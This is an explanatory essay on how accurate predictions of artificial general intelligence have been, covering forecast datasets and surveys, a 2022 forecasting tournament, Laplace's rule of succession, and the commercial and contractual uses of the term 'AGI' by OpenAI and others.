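People have also underestimated how fast customers would take up AI, as Anthropic's revenue figures show. Most forecasters on a panel that includes Todd expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Predictions about AI replacing people fail most often.

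The sample is small, and most of the predictions about jobs came from people known for bold claims. But there is reason to expect the pattern to continue, because AI can replace a group of workers only if it can do the work and employers, customers and regulators let it. If there is a 50% chance that AI gains the ability by a given date, and a 40% chance that it replaces the workers by that date if it does, the chance of replacement is 20%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are about ability, so they could come true even if most offices still look much as they do now.

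## How accurate are AI forecasts as a group, and do past failures count against new ones?

People remember the boldest predictions, so the famous ones are a poor guide to what most forecasters believed. Several researchers have tried to get a more representative sample by collecting every dated prediction they could find or by asking large groups the same questions.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

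In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These were 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

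They also tested the popular joke that AI researchers always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke did not hold up.

There are good reasons to expect people to be bad at predicting AGI. Forecasters develop sound judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right, as they do with weather, but someone who predicts AGI in 20 years may get one result in a whole career. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate how long a known kind of work will take, such as finishing a video game, but not when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 whose solution nobody could have dated. (The proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.) Forecasts of AGI could be fairly good if it is an extension of current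 AI, because that would mostly take known work, but they are close to guesses if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

### An error in the spreadsheet

The finding about experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without giving further reasons. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert, while Ben Goertzel did not. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

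Armstrong then redid the comparison with proper groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

So the groups do differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to go into the field.

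AI Impacts removed duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person from this data, leaving 65 predictions. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public predictions tend to be about ten years earlier than similar people's survey answers, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them.

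Armstrong and Sotala's other inference, from failed predictions to current ones, has a subtler problem. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that predictions already known to be wrong disproportionately have short timelines. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2012, 60 of the 120 predictions have failed, and half of those are 10-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the rest even if forecasters keep making the same kinds of predictions. If the timelines are the same, later forecasters must have been predicting differently from earlier ones.

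AI Impacts compared old and new predictions and found that those made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All were below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Forecasters who keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away as the decades pass may be ignoring the evidence, but the pattern can also be reasonable. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying every year, so the expected wait until it decays stays the same however long it has lasted. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI depends on a lucky discovery could say "about 20 years" every year in good faith.

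### How widespread was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973 but doubts that the published forecasts represent the field. Of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned data, 46 came from three sources: five from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of the organisation that commissioned the search came from the futurist circle, so the searchers may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

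Most early AI papers gave no date, and researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Some did voice their doubts. On a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks someone who had spent a week or more studying the field in the 1960s would probably have sided with Pierce.

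The best evidence about ordinary researchers is a 1972 survey of computer scientists, which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published in 1973. According to Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, 63 people answered the question about human-level AI, and their median estimate was 50 years. That is more cautious than the usual median in later surveys, 30 to 40 years. But the survey seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself.

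The survey is evidence against the idea that AI researchers have said AGI was twenty years away every year since Dartmouth. It can't show what they thought in the 1950s, because by 1972 they had already seen machine translation fail and several of Simon's deadlines pass.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

After 1972, nobody seems to have surveyed experts about human-level AI again until 2005. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

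The largest surveys are a series run by AI Impacts and its collaborators. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares them. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The researchers asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each consisting of a year and the probability of reaching this level by then. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

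| Survey | People who took part | Even odds for all tasks | 10% chance for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2025 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2029 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2027 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the newly added venues, so the additions don't explain the 13-year shift.

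The wording of the questions affected the forecasts even more than the arrival of ChatGPT did. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for the year implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while those given a year and asked for the probability implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though jobs consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. It may be partly due to the surrounding questions, since the people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon.

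Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so a date like 2047 is better read as "some time in the next few decades" than as the result of a calculation.

One of the survey's more specific forecasts has already gone badly wrong. In 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. That meant AI would not solve such a problem until the 2040s at the earliest. AI agents found a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, although people dispute how much of the idea came from the agents.

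Later experts were closer but still too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review, describes a 2025 panel that estimated the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put it at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues knew of no large survey on the date of human-level AI more recent than the one from 2023. The AAAI survey of early 2025 covered methods, not dates. It is therefore unclear when most AI researchers now expect human-level AI, and the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 are not a representative sample.

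### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments score people's predictions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

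Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

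These four errors are closer to one mistake than to four, because faster progress in language models would raise all the results together. But the mistake was large, and superforecasters were further off than experts.

The climate questions are a reason for caution about trusting experts on AI. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen by more than superforecasters did. Experts may have expected more change in every technology, which would have made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

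Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either side's views on long-term threats.

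People forecast AI progress better over short periods. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey about AI progress in 2025, which 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Many of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so people with fairly early dates for AGI can still judge the next 12 months well. However, their accuracy on benchmarks is little evidence of whether 2040 is right.

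A bigger question in the tournament, still open, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

Every prediction that AGI would arrive by a date now past has failed. This was inevitable, because people would have stopped predicting AGI once it arrived. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected all failed for the same reason, that there was no AGI by 2012. Its absence would be the same evidence about how hard AGI is whether nobody, 15 people or 1,500 people had predicted otherwise.

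A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much the long wait should count. It applies to repeated trials whose chance of success is unknown but constant, and it treats every possible chance as equally likely at the start. After $n$ failures and no successes, the probability of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is

$$P = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year, or about 1.4%, and a 10/81 chance in the next ten years, or about 12%. After only ten failures, the rule would have given 8% for the next year. The failures therefore count against AGI arriving soon, but they lower the chance gradually and never to zero.

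New evidence can outweigh past failures. Suppose someone observes something ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. The 12% estimate, based on seventy years of failure, corresponds to odds of 10 to 71. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 100 to 71, or a probability of about 58%.

The forecasters' record matters when the only new evidence is somebody's word, and a history of false alarms is a good reason to give another announcement little weight. For example, an executive might have a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The announcement would then be only one and a half times as likely if it is true, and would raise the chance that AGI is near from 12% to about 17%. If the executive would make the announcement either way, the chance would stay at 12%.

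But that history doesn't weaken other kinds of evidence. Simon's error about chess doesn't make METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete any less accurate. Someone who rejects that evidence needs to find a fault in the measurements or in the inference from those tasks to general intelligence. Forecasters have also erred in both directions, so anyone who discounts early dates because of Simon and Minsky should also discount confident denials because of the olympiad.

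### What counts as a trial?

The 12% depends heavily on treating each year as one trial. In 1960 a handful of researchers shared a few slow computers, so that year was hardly as good an attempt at AGI as 2026. Counting research or computation instead can give a very different answer, as these invented figures show:

| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in ten years | After evidence ten times likelier if AGI is near |
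|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 70 | 10 | 12% | 58% |
| A fixed amount of research | 70 | 140 | 66% | 95% |
| A tenfold increase in computation | 20 | 4 | 16% | 66% |

In the second row, the next ten years bring twice as much research as all the years since 1956 combined, which would happen if research grew by about 12% a year. The history is the same as in the first row, but most of the attempts are still to come. This row probably overstates the chance, since many researchers working at once will duplicate some of one another's work.

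The result also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. Someone who began with a 1% chance for the first year would now, after 70 years without AGI, give about 6% for the next ten years, and the same tenfold evidence would raise that to 37%.

Tom Davidson used this kind of reasoning to make a full forecast in a 2021 report, with what he called semi-informative priors. Grace and colleagues list the median date from such a model as later than 2100. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a similar answer, because its median wait is one year longer than the time already spent, or 71 years now. Other models that Grace and colleagues list have medians from 2052 to after 3000, so the choice of model can matter more than anything in the historical record.

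The choice of trial also depends on what one thinks AGI requires. If AGI is an extension of current AI, it makes sense to count trials by computation, and the years when computers had little power barely count as attempts. If AGI needs a new idea, more computation adds trials only as far as it helps people or machines find one, and nobody knows how many ideas are left to try.

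## Why has general intelligence been promised so often?

Critics disagree about why people have made so many failed predictions of AGI. Some blame mistakes in reasoning, and others blame money or the term AGI itself. The cause matters because an honest researcher can correct a mistake once somebody points it out, but someone who is paid to be optimistic has less reason to.

### Programs named after hopes

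In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" can easily convince himself and others that the program understands something. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anybody still believed the program understood anything. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the passage and applies it to benchmarks. When programs beat people on tests with names like the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a narrow part of reading, and a program could often pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

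McDermott also mocked the researcher who finds the faults in version one of his program and then behaves as if he had written version two. Ireson-Paine thought this was still happening 33 years later. This habit can lead researchers to promise too much, because it is easy to mistake a list of known faults for a schedule for fixing them.

Wishful names are still common for AI systems and benchmarks. OpenAI's "automated research intern" needed frequent help from researchers. The ARC-AGI benchmark has the goal in its name, so ARC Prize has to explain repeatedly that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

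But McDermott said that a programmer who uses such a name is begging the question only "until proven innocent", so a program's results can justify its name. Astra would still have finished unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people usually need if OpenAI had called it G0034. That result is impressive under any name, but "Welcome to the G0034 era" is less so. Glassner (2026), in *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)*, recommends a similar exercise, and mentally replaces "AGI" with "bopperousness" whenever he sees it outside a technical paper. Wishful naming probably explains more of the optimism of the 1970s, when programs had few measured results, than of the optimism of 2026.

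### Mitchell's other fallacies

Wishful mnemonics are one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for the cycle of optimism and disappointment in AI. She wrote in mid-2021, over a year before ChatGPT, so her explanation can now be checked against five more years of evidence.

Another is that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, which is also called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Her examples of supposed first steps are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to little, but OpenAI kept developing the same kind of model as GPT-3 and eventually built systems that solve open problems in mathematics. That doesn't show that this approach will lead all the way to AGI, but it has gone well beyond a first step.

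The next fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation, making sense of a scene and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for AI. Conversation is no longer one of them, but her general point has held up well. Models that prove famous theorems still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee, so anyone who judges AI by its mathematics will expect too much of it in an office.

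Mitchell's argument against the remaining fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, has held up least well. She argues that human thought depends on the body, emotions and common sense, and that nobody knows whether these can be separated. But systems without bodies have now done a lot of work that people need intelligence to do. Her defenders could say that the models learned their common sense from human writing. That may be right, but it would still mean that a machine doesn't need a body of its own.

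A broader problem is that all four fallacies lead to optimism, whereas the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were much too pessimistic about AI's test scores. If these fallacies still dominated expert judgment, the forecasters should have overestimated the scores. Mitchell could fairly reply that her fallacies are about inferring general intelligence from a test score, which forecasters did not have to do to answer the tournament's benchmark questions. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but there has been no winter so far.

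### Money, staff and headlines

Some promises have come from those with a stake in the research. In 1958, the US Navy, which was funding Frank Rosenblatt's research, demonstrated his perceptron. The New York Times then reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

AGI was at first OpenAI's whole business plan. Altman told an audience in 2019 that the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. When people laughed, he said he really believed it. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI had no business model before it released DALL-E and ChatGPT. Anyone who did not believe in AGI had little reason to invest in the company.

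The sums later became much larger. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, chief executive of SoftBank, said that "AGI is coming very, very soon". He was speaking at a White House event announcing the Stargate data-centre project, which SoftBank was helping to fund as a main backer. Hanna and Bender open their essay with his words and argue that the term "AGI" helps technology companies collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability for what they do with it.

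The goal of building AGI also helps companies hire researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would pursue general intelligence, he told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. He also said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence.

A fashionable label can raise a share price by itself. The best evidence is a study by the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau of companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AGI announcements. But Jensen Huang, who declared in September that AGI had arrived, could benefit financially from the claim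 because he runs the company that sells most of the chips for building it.

Journalists prefer a bold claim to a careful one. On the day Astra launched, Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, predicted that every headline would be Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios used it. Fortune's headline was about Astra's ability to operate a computer, but its article, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), also reported the remark.

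This explanation doesn't easily account for people who promised AGI when it did them no good. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Ben Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". He did so anyway, and Vinge and Kurzweil published some of their best-known forecasts in the same decade. Money probably has more effect on how many people repeat a promise, and how loudly, than on whether anyone makes it.

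### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

For several years, the word AGI had a legal function. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's mission, since the founders thought AGI too important to belong to one company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed:

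| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | AGI requires systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights last until AGI, and an independent panel must verify any declaration |
| April 2026 | Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of progress |

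The 2023 terms were confidential until The Information reported them in December 2024. They are a strange definition of general intelligence, because a narrow program that designed enough profitable drugs would meet it, while a machine with every ability of a well-educated adult would fail if it cost too much to run. But the two companies had opposing interests and needed a test they could check, which is easier to do with profit than with cognitive versatility.

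In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the payments are 20% of OpenAI's revenue and are now capped. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

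On September 3, reporters asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. According to a New Stack account quoted by Siegler, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI may have started claiming AGI because the claim no longer had legal consequences, but the timing also fits the simpler explanation that Astra was much better than earlier models. The years before April 2026 are also some evidence against the view that the company says whatever benefits it. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's rights, yet it never did so. However, it also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and an early declaration would probably have ended in court. Neither company has explained why it agreed to the new terms.

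### Altman's changing use of the word

Altman's view of the term AGI has shifted repeatedly. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That same month, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported that he had called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview with Bloomberg. By August he was calling it "not a super-useful term", according to Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025). Windows Central quotes him as saying of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter has defined it since 2018.

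In February 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to a Verge item copied in techyes.pages.dev's *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*. Then, days before Astra's launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, as Information Age reported. His company's president used the term to market Astra the same week or soon after.

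Critics have suggested a motive for the dismissals too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, told Fortune that calling the term useless was "a way for the company to steer clear of regulation", as quoted in the newsletter enlightenedspectator. He may be right. But if Altman promotes AGI to raise money and dismisses it to avoid regulation, self-interest explains both positions, and we can infer very little from either about how close AGI is.

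Altman complained in the Bloomberg interview that some people would call each of OpenAI's five levels AGI. A less cynical reading is also possible, because someone can reasonably think a word is too vague to measure progress with and still use it to name their goal, as politicians do with "prosperity".

### Is the missing definition useful?

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the lack of an agreed definition of AGI lets each company use the threshold that suits it. Whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can say it has arrived, and such an announcement can affect share prices, regulation and public research budgets. More evidence about AI won't settle the disagreement over definitions, because the competing definitions measure different things.

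As an exercise, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. The claim succeeded only under the family based on task performance. It failed under three others, and the economic one required evidence about jobs that was not available. The claim is persuasive partly because it tacitly combines a standard that sounds demanding, "well-educated adult", with one that is easy to meet, "many tasks". Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't settle whether today's models are AGI.

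The proposed remedy is to ask of any definition who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. For example, under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI at first decided whether it had achieved AGI. The partners then changed that arrangement twice within seven years, which they could do because both were parties to the agreement. A government that writes a company's definition of AGI into law has no say when the company revises it.

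This is a good argument for public definitions, but it doesn't show that anybody keeps the term vague on purpose. Biologists have argued for generations about what a species is, though nobody profits from the disagreement. Vagueness also hurts the companies. When Brockman announced the AGI era, experts who might have been impressed by Astra spent the week arguing about the word instead.

### Should researchers give up the term?

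Some critics want to drop AGI as an idea or a goal, regardless of anyone's motives. Mitchell told Science Friday that she dislikes the term because it is "so ill-defined" and because she doubts that even humans have general intelligence. She thinks people have specific abilities suited to their environments.

In an October 2025 essay, Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because the belief is flexible enough to survive every failed date, its believers think they see a truth most people miss, and it offers salvation or doom. He did not mean that companies were plotting in secret. The comparison is fair, particularly for people who keep moving the date without saying why. But a belief can outlast many failed dates and still be true. The belief that a computer would become chess champion outlasted failed dates for 30 years before it came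 true. Some believers also behave unlike conspiracy theorists. The AI Futures Project, for example, grades its own predictions and explains its revisions.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". They think that sharing the term creates an illusion of agreement, and that a field can adopt a goal because of funding and fashion, without anyone having shown that it is the best one. In their view, appealing to generality also lets developers postpone awkward questions about what a system is for and who should have a say in it. They would prefer several specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

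The history of the field is mixed evidence on whether aiming at general intelligence helps. Work on specific goals such as chess and Go produced excellent programs that could do nothing else. The most widely useful systems so far came from a company that was aiming at AGI, though text prediction might have led to them whatever the company's stated goal. The complaint that promising AGI postpones questions about what a system is good for is harder to answer, since a developer who promises a system that can do everything never has to show that it does any particular thing well.

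Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different objection in their 2025 essay *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. They expect no event in AI to be as unmistakable, or to have such immediate consequences, as the first nuclear explosion, because businesses and institutions take decades to make full use of a new technology, however capable it is. An announcement of AGI would therefore give a company or a government little idea of what to do next. If they are right, this also helps explain why people keep announcing AGI, since no particular event has to happen first.

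Brockman now partly agrees. According to Forlini, he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted. The main gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is AI research, where developers are their own customers and can adopt new systems in days. The contribution that METR estimates AI has made to Anthropic's progress did not depend on adoption in the rest of the economy. So there might be an important threshold in AI research, even if "AGI" is the wrong name for it.

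### Sincere believers and interested sceptics

Self-interest can't explain people who warn about AGI at their own expense. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. Geoffrey Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he was 75 and could afford to leave.

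Some critics respond that warnings are also advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. This is plausible when an executive signs an open letter and stays in the job, but much less so when someone gives up money to leave. Sincere predictions can still be wrong, however. Herbert Simon believed his 1957 predictions so firmly that he still defended them four decades later.

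Sceptics have interests as well. Yann LeCun and François Chollet both have companies developing rival methods. Goertzel, who told Musser that Astra still lacks a creative spark, has been building his own AGI systems for decades. Hanna and Bender published a book, *The AI Con*, a few weeks before their essay on AGI appeared. Having an interest doesn't make any of them wrong, and the same goes for Altman and Huang. Aguilera Briones, who admits to a professional stake in the argument, makes this point about definitions. A criterion isn't false just because its author profits from it, but it is less independent, like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

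Statements therefore deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. ARC Prize's reputation depends on finding tasks that AI can't do, but it reported that Astra had played its games more efficiently than people. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to present Astra as safe, but it acknowledged at the launch that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Both statements are better evidence about Astra than Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.
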